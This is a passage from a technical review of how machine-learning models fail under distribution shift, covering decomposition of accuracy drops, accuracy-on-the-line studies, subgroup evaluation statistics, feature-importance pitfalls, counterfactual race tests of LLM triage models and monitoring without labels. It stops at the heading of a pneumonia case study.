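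Most of these tasks divide people by place or social circumstances, but TabReD, a benchmark from Yandex Research, divides its data by time. Its eight datasets come from working systems at Yandex and from Kaggle competitions. They have a median of 261 columns, compared with 13 to 23 in earlier benchmarks.

### Dividing a drop between changed inputs and a changed link

A model can do worse in a new place because the people there have different recorded characteristics, or because people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each contributes. In the paper's example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

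The link between inputs and outcome can only be compared for kinds of people who live in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared population, which gives most weight to kinds of people who are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of people with characteristics x in the old and new places, the shared population has frequencies proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

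Let E_old(x) and E_new(x) be the model's error rates on such people in the two places. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

1. the mean of E_old in the shared population, minus its mean in the old place (changed inputs)
2. the mean of E_new in the shared population, minus the mean of E_old in the same population (changed link)
3. the mean of E_new in the new place, minus its mean in the shared population (changed inputs)

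For example, suppose 80% of people in the old place are under 60 and 20% are older, while the new place has the reverse. The formula then makes the shared population half younger and half older. Suppose the model's errors are as follows.

| | Younger people | Older people | Shared population | Everyone in that place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the old place | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Error in the new place | 20% | 40% | 30% | 36% |

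The error rises by 22 points. The first difference is 20 − 14 = 6 points, the second is 30 − 20 = 10, and the third is 36 − 30 = 6. The changed link accounts for the second difference, which is 10 of the 22 points, and the larger share of older people accounts for the other 12.

Real data contain too many combinations of characteristics to list, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to estimate whether a person comes from West Virginia or Maryland. If the samples are equally large, each person's weight is the estimated probability that someone with their characteristics comes from the other state. People whose own state the model predicts with high confidence get a low weight, because few people like them live in the other state.

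The three differences suggest different remedies. If the first is large, the new place has more of the people whose outcomes were already hard to predict, and reweighting the training data may help. If the second is large, the old data may be a poor guide to the new place, and the developer has to collect outcomes there or find an extra input that accounts for the difference. If the third is large, the new place has kinds of people who were rare or absent in training, and the developer needs examples of them.

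### What WhyShift found

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic data to build a benchmark called WhyShift. They constructed the shift in the last row of the table by changing the mix of ages within California.

| Data and split | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed link |
|---|---|---|
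| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The study examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The changed link accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of them (80% according to the paper's introduction). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changed links are still the most common kind of shift there, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

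Missing columns are a likely reason. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) points out that people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from, so changed inputs are the usual problem with images. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, such as the state of the local economy, so two people with identical records in California and Puerto Rico can have very different incomes. What counts as a changed link therefore depends on the table's columns. If the table included local wages, some of the same drop might count as a change in the inputs.

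The results seem to conflict with those of Gardner and colleagues, who found that the gaps in TableShift followed the outcome's frequency and had no clear relation to their measure of a changed link. The tasks differ, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the two findings can also describe the same event. If an outcome becomes rarer and nothing else changes, a person with given characteristics is less likely to have it, just as a blurred animal on sand was less likely to be a cow where cows were scarce. Cai and colleagues' method can count the resulting errors as a changed link, while a study that tracks frequencies would attribute them to the change in the outcome's frequency.

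A drop in accuracy may also mean only that the new place is harder to predict for any model. Liu, Wang and colleagues check this with the relative regret:

(error in the new place of the model trained elsewhere) / (lowest error that the same type of model can reach there) − 1

If the imported model has an error of 24% and a model fitted to the new place could reach 20%, the relative regret is 0.2. They calculated it for five popular datasets used to compare demographic groups, training on the largest group defined by sex and race and testing on the smallest. The regret was small in all five, so the model trained on the largest group was close to the best available for the smallest. The smallest group's error rate can still be high, but retraining the same type of model on that group's data would not reduce it much.

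The method can also guide data collection. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu, Wang and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to find where the link between inputs and outcomes differed most. The tree picked out college-educated people in business and education jobs, so a developer could collect outcomes for them first. Explaining the difference still requires knowledge of the two labour markets.

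### Tabular foundation models under the same shifts

The models in the first TableShift comparison predate the current tabular foundation models. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine of these newer models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks. It used each model with its default settings, without adapting it to protect small groups.

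Models generally had a lower AUROC on the new population, by 0.003 to 0.060, although the paper mentions a few that did slightly better there. The drop was largest for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, where the training and test cases differed in household poverty, and smallest for predicting who votes, where models were trained on other US regions and tested on the South.

Pretraining on real tables brought no clear advantage in robustness over pretraining on synthetic ones. The models that Loza and colleagues classed as pretrained on real tables had a slightly higher median AUROC on the new populations, about 0.78 compared with 0.77, because their AUROC was higher to begin with. It fell more on the new populations, by about 0.019 on average compared with 0.012 for the models pretrained on synthetic tables.

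This comparison of pretraining is weak. The paper puts TabFM, a Google model, in the real-data group but describes it as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. TabFM and LimiX, another of the nine, also have no results for voting because running them on that dataset was too expensive, so the group averages cover different tasks.

Three datasets are also very few for drawing conclusions about kinds of shift, since poverty, region and credit risk each appear only once. The home credit task has 278 test cases from the training side. With that many cases, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the gaps, even if both outcomes are equally common. The study gives stronger evidence that these models are still vulnerable to real shifts than that any one is more robust than another.

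On the home credit task, the tree model's accuracy fell by 22.6 points in TableShift, but Loza and colleagues found only a moderate fall in AUROC for the newer models. The newer models may be better, but the choice of measure could also explain the difference. A large change in the share of people who repay would produce the same pattern, because AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is.

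### Whether better models also do better elsewhere

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong evidence that the most accurate model at home will also be the most accurate elsewhere, which matters to developers who can't test a model in every new place. The paper compared many models on pairs of test sets, including the WILDS satellite and wildlife pictures and new versions of standard image collections. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy lay close to a straight line, regardless of network type, settings, amount of training data or length of training.

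The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can fall sharply even when the correlation is strong. If every model lost exactly one unit on this scale, the correlation would be perfect, but a model with 84% accuracy at home would have 50% elsewhere, and one with 97.7% would have 84%.

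Where the line relating models' accuracy in the original place to their accuracy in a new one holds, it helps in choosing between models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also used it to estimate accuracy in a new place without labels from that place, based on how often pairs of models agree.

Some researchers also concluded from the line that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A shortcut raises accuracy in the original setting and lowers it in settings where the correlation fails. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, the most accurate models in the original setting would be the least accurate in the new ones, and the line would slope downwards.

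But Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including the tumour slides from different hospitals. Gardner and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.81 for tabular data, but they calculated it across all 15 tasks together. All models tend to score high on both test sets for an easy task and low on both for a hard one, so the correlation across tasks can be high even if home accuracy doesn't help choose a model for any single task.

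In WhyShift, which considers each pair of places separately, the relation between accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere depended on the kind of shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured this relation by R², the share of the variation in accuracy elsewhere that a straight-line fit to home accuracy explains. R² was 0.75 and 0.84 in the two comparisons where changed inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy, and between 0.04 and 0.51 in the five where a changed link between inputs and outcome caused most of it. The ranking of methods also varied between these comparisons, so the best method for one pair of places did not reliably predict the best for another.

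### Wrong labels combined with a shortcut

Mistakes in the training labels can reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of the satellite pictures in which region was correlated with land use type and labels were corrupted with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those that were more accurate on new data from the training distribution were less accurate on the ordinary WILDS test set.

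The relation was positive when the labels were clean, even though the region was still a misleading cue. It was weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the networks did not fit all of them. The reversal therefore required both memorised label errors and a spurious correlation.

Their explanation is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each such detail makes the model sensitive to changes that should not matter. They prove a version of this for linear models. Suppose the model puts weight on k irrelevant inputs, with sizes between τ and M, and the shift pushes these inputs against the model's answer by γ on average, with random variation σ. If C is the highest score that the model gives to any case it classifies as positive, and C is less than kτγ, the probability that the shift flips a positive answer is at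 least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With weights of 0.1, C = 5 and γ = σ = 1, this is 57% for 60 irrelevant inputs and almost 100% for 100. A larger training set with the same rate of labelling mistakes contains more mistakes for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, when some labels were wrong, more data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it on other distributions. The satellite experiment had noise in half its labels, far more than a carefully checked dataset would have, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does.

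### Curved relations between groups

The relation can also bend when only the shares of groups change. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which a majority supplied, for example, 90% of the training cases. The new test set was half majority and half minority, so for each model

accuracy at home = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

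accuracy elsewhere = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

In a plot of minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models lay along a curve, described as a moon shape. The curve was more pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious correlation, such as Waterbirds, than in the three where the minority was merely rare. Strengthening the correlation in controlled experiments also made the curve more pronounced. These experiments are better evidence about cause than the comparison between datasets.

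On parts of the curve, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Under the two formulas, if a new model gains one point on the majority, its home accuracy rises as long as it loses less than nine points on the minority, but its accuracy on the balanced set falls if it loses more than one. For example, a model with 85% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority has a home accuracy of 82.5% and scores 72.5% on the balanced set. A model with 95% and 40% has a home accuracy of 89.5% and scores 67.5% on the balanced set. A developer who compared only home accuracy would choose the second model, despite its lower accuracy on the minority and the balanced set.

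Liang and colleagues still found that a model's accuracy in its original setting predicted its accuracy in other settings quite precisely. To make such predictions, a developer would need to know the shape of the curve relating the two, and assuming a straight line would overestimate how accurate some models are in new settings.

### Subsets hidden in a pooled test set

Most of these comparisons give each model a single score for the whole new population. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this hides subsets of the new population where models that do better on the original population do worse.

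The method starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data, and a record of which new cases each model gets right. It gives every case a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to select a subset of a chosen size for which the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible. Finally, it measures the correlation again on models that were not used in the selection.

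The most striking result was for chest X-rays, where models learned from four collections to detect any abnormality and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test cases but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Such subsets varied greatly in size. In a benchmark of objects in photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of the 3,929 pictures.

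The checks with separate models partly address the concern that a search through thousands of cases will always find some that fit. The negative correlation for chest X-rays weakened but persisted when the search and the check used different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Among the cases that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so the method was not simply selecting hard or mislabelled cases.

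These checks use new models but the same test cases. A stronger test would be to describe the subset, find new patients who fit the description and see whether the correlation is negative for them too. That would be difficult because the selected X-rays have no simple description. They differ from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often some conditions occur, but most of the other datasets lack this information. Salaudeen and colleagues had a language model propose descriptions of the selected pictures, such as "frost" or "motion blur", and found the results inconsistent.

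A correlation also measures how consistent a relation is, not how large. If the subset makes up 77% of the cases, performance on the other 23% must vary much more from model to model for the overall correlation to be so strongly positive. Suppose a model that does better than another on data like its training data is one point worse on the subset but 15 points better on the rest, making it about 2.7 points better overall. Most patients would be slightly worse off with that model and a minority much better off, which is less alarming than the correlation of −0.60 suggests.

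Salaudeen and colleagues' preprint calls the positive correlation "often" an artefact of pooling, while the abstract of the published version says only that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The subsets give good reason to doubt that a straight line rules out shortcuts, but they do not identify which shortcut a model has learned. To find that out, a tester has to change the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the case the same.

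## Tests for a finished model that cannot be inspected

Testers outside the organisation that owns a model can often only send it cases and read its answers. Several useful tests need nothing else, but each misses some problems, so a pass rules out less than it may seem to. A pass also applies only to the model tested, because retraining with the same code and data can produce a model that behaves differently.

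### Results by group and their uncertainty

The most direct test is to run the model on cases with known outcomes and calculate its accuracy in each group. Suppose it gets 18 of the 20 people in a group right. Its observed accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would do at least this well about 9% of the time.

This interval comes from a formula called the Wilson score interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends over the usual approximation for small samples. If p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, then

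centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The usual formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 77% to 103%, which includes impossible values. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the formula's interval has zero width when the model makes no mistakes, as if 20 correct answers out of 20 proved that the model is always right. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%.

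Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that only people who have a condition count towards the rate of missed cases. The sample for estimating that rate can therefore be much smaller than the group. If 10% of a group of 200 patients are ill, the tester has 20 patients to estimate it from.

Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose a model is equally accurate in 32 groups, and each group is tested separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore advises testers to correct for the number of groups and to report the smallest difference their test could have detected.

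A real gap in scores between groups does not prove that the model is faulty either, because the best achievable score usually differs between them (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025).

A test may find no gap because none exists, because the group is too small, or because the tester examined the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues stress that the printed result looks the same in each case. They demonstrated this on synthetic data with a tool meant to identify the cause of a disparity. The tool was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of suspect columns, it identified none of 48 known causes and gave no warning.

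### Sharing information between small groups

Groups shrink quickly when a tester combines attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It has 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age band and ethnicity gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients.

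Statistical models can improve the estimates for small groups by borrowing information from the others. One older method, called empirical Bayes, moves each group's result towards the overall average:

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (group's own result − average)

Here τ² measures how much true accuracy varies between groups, σ² is the variance of a single case and n is the group's size. Suppose average accuracy is 80%, τ is five percentage points and σ² is 0.16. If the model gets three of six patients right, the estimate is about 77%, because six patients are weak evidence. If it gets 300 of 600 right, the estimate is about 53%.

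The method of Herlihy and colleagues also uses the attributes that groups share. It estimates accuracy in a group as a baseline plus separate effects for sex, age and ethnicity, plus an adjustment for the particular combination. It can also include clinical averages for the group, such as the mean number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty keeps the effects and adjustments at zero unless the data support them, and the results of larger groups count for more. As the penalty grows from zero, the estimates move from each group's own result to a single estimate for all groups. The tester chooses the penalty in between whose estimates best predict data left out of the fit.

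Herlihy and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and comparing its estimates with results from the full data. The estimates were much more accurate than results calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

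Organisations that use the same model can also pool their results, which is the aim of *SureMap* (2024). This could help a small clinic that has few patients from some groups.

Borrowing can hide a failure that occurs only in one small combination. In the empirical Bayes example, the estimate for the group of six would be 77% even if the model's true accuracy there were 50%. Borrowing also cannot make up for a severe lack of data. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in the rate of missed readmissions, but concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

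### Searching for failing groups that nobody named

A tester can only compare groups that someone has thought of, unless a computer searches for others. One way to search is to fit a small decision tree to the model's errors. The computer finds the yes-or-no question, such as "Is the patient over 60?", that best separates wrong answers from right ones, then repeats this within each part. Each final branch is a group with a readable description, such as "over 60, living in a rural area, with no earlier visits". Liu, Wang and colleagues used a similar tree on census data, but to look for changes in the link between inputs and outcome. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) cites several other methods that find regions with readable descriptions where a shift affects a model.

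Such searches can find groups with low accuracy even when the model works equally well for everyone, because some groups do badly by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate everywhere and the search covers 1,000 separate groups of 20 people. In about 11 of them, the model will score 70% or less. The tester therefore needs to search for weak groups in one part of the data and measure the error for those groups again in another part.

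Disagreement between models can also guide the search, since two models that give a patient different answers cannot both be right. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* presents a method for finding patient groups in which clinical models may disagree. When the method was applied, the strongest reliable signal came from the broad group of patients with a cardiac diagnosis, and estimates for smaller cardiac groups were less certain. Comparing models shows where to investigate but not which model is wrong, and it misses errors that the models share because they rely on the same shortcut.

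A search that finds nothing has covered only the groups that its questions can describe and that appear in the test data. If the data do not record which scanner took each image, a tree cannot find a group defined by scanner. Searches that do not require a description can find other groups, but the results may be hard to use. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues selected a set of chest X-rays but found no simple description of them.

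### Reweighting test cases to simulate a correlation shift

A tester can estimate how a model would perform under a different correlation by reweighting the test cases. Each case's weight is the share of cases with its combination of the correlated values in the new setting, divided by that combination's share in the test set.

For example, suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for most patients who have pneumonia and a fixed scanner for most who do not. The tester wants to know how a model would perform at a hospital where the choice of scanner is unrelated to the illness.

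| Patients | Number in test set | Model's accuracy | Share at new hospital | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable scanner | 450 | 96% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Ill, fixed scanner | 50 | 60% | 25% | 5 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 50 | 50% | 25% | 5 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 450 | 98% | 25% | 0.56 |

The model's accuracy is 92.8% on the original test set but 76% after reweighting. The reweighted estimate has a larger margin of error, about five percentage points compared with 1.6, because half of its weight comes from 100 patients.

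Reweighting cannot provide evidence about a combination that is absent from the data. If the test set had no healthy patients scanned with the portable machine, their weight would be 25% divided by zero. From the other three combinations, the tester could conclude only that accuracy at the new hospital would be between 63.5%, if the model got all of the missing patients wrong, and 88.5%, if it got them all right. If there were two such patients, each would have a weight of 125, and together they would determine a quarter of the result. The tester would have to collect new cases or create them by editing existing ones.

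The calculation also assumes that patients within each combination are alike in both places. If the new hospital uses portable scanners only for people too ill to stand, its healthy portable-scanner patients may be quite different, or there may be none. A good reweighted score therefore shows that the model predicts well when the mix of known combinations changes, but the model may still fail on new kinds of patient within those combinations.

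### Shuffling one of two correlated inputs

Testers often want to know which inputs a model relies on. A popular test, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one input among the test cases and leaves everything else alone. If x′ᵢ is case i after shuffling, the importance of the input is the increase in mean loss:

importance = (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)]

The test works with any model and needs no retraining, but it can mislead when inputs are correlated. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate beyond that data.

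Shuffling an input to measure its importance can produce a false score when inputs are correlated. In one experiment, researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 cases with two inputs correlated at 0.9, only the first of which affected the outcome. The cases lay close to a diagonal line, so almost none combined a high value of one input with a low value of the other. Where it had data, the forest correctly relied mainly on the first input. In the empty corners, each tree had to use an average from cases at one end of the diagonal or the other, so the prediction also varied with the second input. Shuffling the second input moved many cases into those corners and changed their predictions, which made the irrelevant input appear important.

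Hooker and Mentch ran a larger simulation with ten inputs whose true importance they knew. When two of the inputs were correlated at 0.9, shuffling ranked them above three others that had the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a larger effect. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear models, whose straight-line extrapolation was correct in this simulation.

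Conditional importance avoids most of these strange cases. The tester draws a new value that is plausible given the case's other inputs, instead of drawing one from the whole dataset. For a man, the new value for pregnancy would always be "no". But the tester has to estimate which values are plausible, which generally requires another statistical model. Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing or shuffling an input and then training a new model, but an outside tester usually cannot do that.

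Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a way to generate plausible values for numerical inputs:

1. Convert every input to a normal scale according to its rank in the data.
2. Predict the input of interest from the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

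An earlier method, which shuffled the errors without the first and last steps, can produce values outside the range of the data. The new method keeps every value within that range. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that it also preserves the relations between inputs if those relations have a form called a Gaussian copula.

For a linear model of Boston house prices that included products of inputs, ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large plots as the most important input, with a score of about 220. The new method gave it 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same fault in SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs by swapping their values in and out. To explain the price of one house, worth $8,800 in the data, SHAP used predictions as low as about minus $1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because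 its predictions are averages of prices in that data.

Conditional importance measures only what an input adds to the information in the others. In the simulation with ten inputs, the correct value for each of the two inputs in the correlated pair was 0.167 when they were made independent and 0.033 when their correlation was 0.9, although their effect on the outcome was the same. A model could therefore depend heavily on two overlapping shortcuts even though each has a low score. Hooker and Mentch recommend testing such inputs together as well as separately.

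Conditional importance also preserves the correlation that might change. If almost every cow in the data stands on grass, the test usually replaces one grass background with another, so it reveals little about how the model handles cows on sand. Ordinary shuffling does create cows on sand, but it doesn't show which new combinations could really occur. A low importance score is therefore weak evidence that a model would still predict well if the correlation changed.

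### Changing a single detail

A more direct test is to change one detail of a case, keep everything else the same and compare the model's answers. If the detail should not matter, the tester does not need to know the true outcome.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They described 120 real cases from hospital records in versions that differed only in the word giving the patient's race. Changing that word from "White" to "Black" changed the rating by at least one level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model.

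Some of these changes may be random, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Random variation should affect both versions about equally, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. With Qwen3, the Black version got the more urgent rating in 80 of the 1,440 readings and the White version in 25, a net shift of about 4%. Across the five models tested, the net shift ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%, always towards more urgent care for Black patients.

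Comparing accuracy by group would not have revealed this shift. For every model, the average error against the hospital's recorded urgency differed by at most 0.034 levels between the two versions. A model's ratings can move closer to the recorded level for some patients and further away for others, with little effect on average error. Wang and colleagues argue that the shift is harmful even though it favours a disadvantaged group, because emergency care is limited and should depend on need.

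The researchers also tested teams in which five copies of a model discussed each case before deciding. They tried four patterns of communication with each of the five models. All 20 combinations still gave the Black versions more urgent ratings on average. The largest average gap was 0.069 levels, equivalent to moving about one patient in 15 by one level. Removing every mention of race before the final decision hardly reduced the gap, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Two of the models also wrote reasons for their ratings, but reading these would not have revealed the role of race, since none of the 1,983 explanations from cases with different decisions mentioned it.

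A model that passes this test could still respond to race through a name, a neighbourhood or a first language, which the test does not change. A model could also pass without being accurate, for example by giving every patient the same rating.

Small edits can also test whether a model is reliable on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, plus three close variants of each. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Unlike in the race test, these edits could change the correct answer, but they were meant to keep the difficulty the same.

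They asked each model every question six times and estimated how often it would be right on all of four tries. If c of the six answers are correct, this probability is the number of ways to choose four correct answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

P(all four correct) = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

If five of six answers to a question are correct, accuracy on a single try is 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn from the six without replacement are all correct is only 5/15, or 33%. For a family of four questions, multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

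The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. If errors were spread evenly and at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The higher figure of 86% suggests that errors are concentrated in a few families of questions. Concentrated errors are easier to manage than random ones if the user can recognise the difficult kinds of question. Here, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

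These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. People also miss some of the questions. Individual testers answered 91% of the originals correctly, even though the set included only questions that at least three of four people had solved. A high score would show that a model is consistent on these variants, but the test would not detect a shortcut that none of the variants disrupts.

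### Monitoring without known outcomes

Once a model is in use, the true outcomes may take a long time to arrive. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the inputs and the model's predictions.

A model's confidence can be a misleading sign of its accuracy when a shortcut fails. In the earlier example with two cues, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% where the background was uninformative, but the model's average confidence would fall only from 95% to 88%.

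*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that try to predict accuracy without outcomes, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, it compared the models' predicted and true rankings. The table shows the rank correlation for three methods. The first counts how many answers exceed a confidence threshold, the second uses agreement between models, and the third compares the mix of predicted labels with the original mix. The last column shows how many of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

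| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Label comparison | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Satellite pictures from WILDS | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
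| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods did well on blurred or noisy pictures, which earlier studies had mostly used, but poorly on groups for which a shortcut fails. Some rankings were almost the reverse of the true order. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because models are confidently wrong about such groups, as when they classify blond men as dark-haired. A high predicted accuracy is therefore least reliable when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for some groups, which is the problem these tests are most needed to detect. The evidence for these groups comes from only three datasets, with 30 models each.

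A less ambitious test signals that accuracy has probably fallen, without estimating by how much. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called CALD, for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. CALD needs access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside tester could not use it.

CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay right on some labelled cases from the original population while changing its answers on a batch of new cases. If the new cases resemble the original ones, these aims conflict, and the loss on the labelled cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can change its answers on them with little effect on the labelled cases, so the loss is lower. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95% of trials with batches known to come from the original population.

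Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 cases. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the share of batches that triggered an alarm in six of the shifts, for two versions of CALD and for a simple check of the model's confidence.

| Data | Change in accuracy (points) | Confidence check | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL |
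|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 37% | 73% | 3% |
| Tumour slides | −8.9 | 97% | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 74% | 71% | 71% |

The confidence check needs only the model's outputs, and it detected most of the harmful shifts. But it raised an alarm for every batch of the income data, on which the model had become more accurate. CALD avoided that mistake but raised false alarms on other datasets. The results may also slightly overstate CALD's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues used known examples of the shifts to choose one of its training settings, though they report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

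They also proved that alarms of this kind must also respond to changes that do no harm. Accuracy falls when the new data contain more of the kinds of case that the model gets wrong, but the alarm responds to changes in other kinds of case too. The alarm can also miss harm, because no method that uses only inputs and predictions can detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. Changes in this link caused most of the larger accuracy drops that Liu, Wang and colleagues found in census and traffic data.

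SHAPSHIFT, from Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, helps explain why a model's average prediction has changed. For an opaque model, it fits a small decision tree that divides people into groups, then works out how much each change in the groups' shares contributed. The result depends on the order in which the changes are applied, so the method averages over all possible orders.

For example, suppose a model approves 80% of employed applicants who earn at least $50,000, 40% of other employed applicants and 10% of applicants without a job. Last year, 80% of applicants had jobs, and half of those earned at least $50,000. This year, the figures are 90% and 70%. The approval rate has risen from 50% to 62.2%. The change in employment adds 5 percentage points if applied first and 5.8 if applied second, an average of 5.4. The change in earnings adds the remaining 6.8 points, also on average.

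Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. For each type of model they tried, including neural networks, the method left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. As a check, they reweighted the data to match each change separately, and the effects on the average prediction were close to the method's estimates.

A complete explanation of this kind does not show whether the predictions are right. The lender in the example would know why approvals had risen, but not whether the new borrowers would repay. Accuracy can also fall while the average prediction stays the same. In the example with two cues, the model labels half of the animals as cows both in training and where the background is uninformative, so SHAPSHIFT would have no change to explain, even though accuracy falls greatly.

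## Comparisons of opaque models with readable ones

Secrecy alone cannot make a model generalise worse, because publishing a secret formula would not change its predictions. Complexity might, because a complex model can fit patterns that a simple one cannot express, and some of those patterns may not hold in other data. Simple models also learn misleading patterns, and in the best-known example, researchers found one because they could read the model.

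### The pneumonia case

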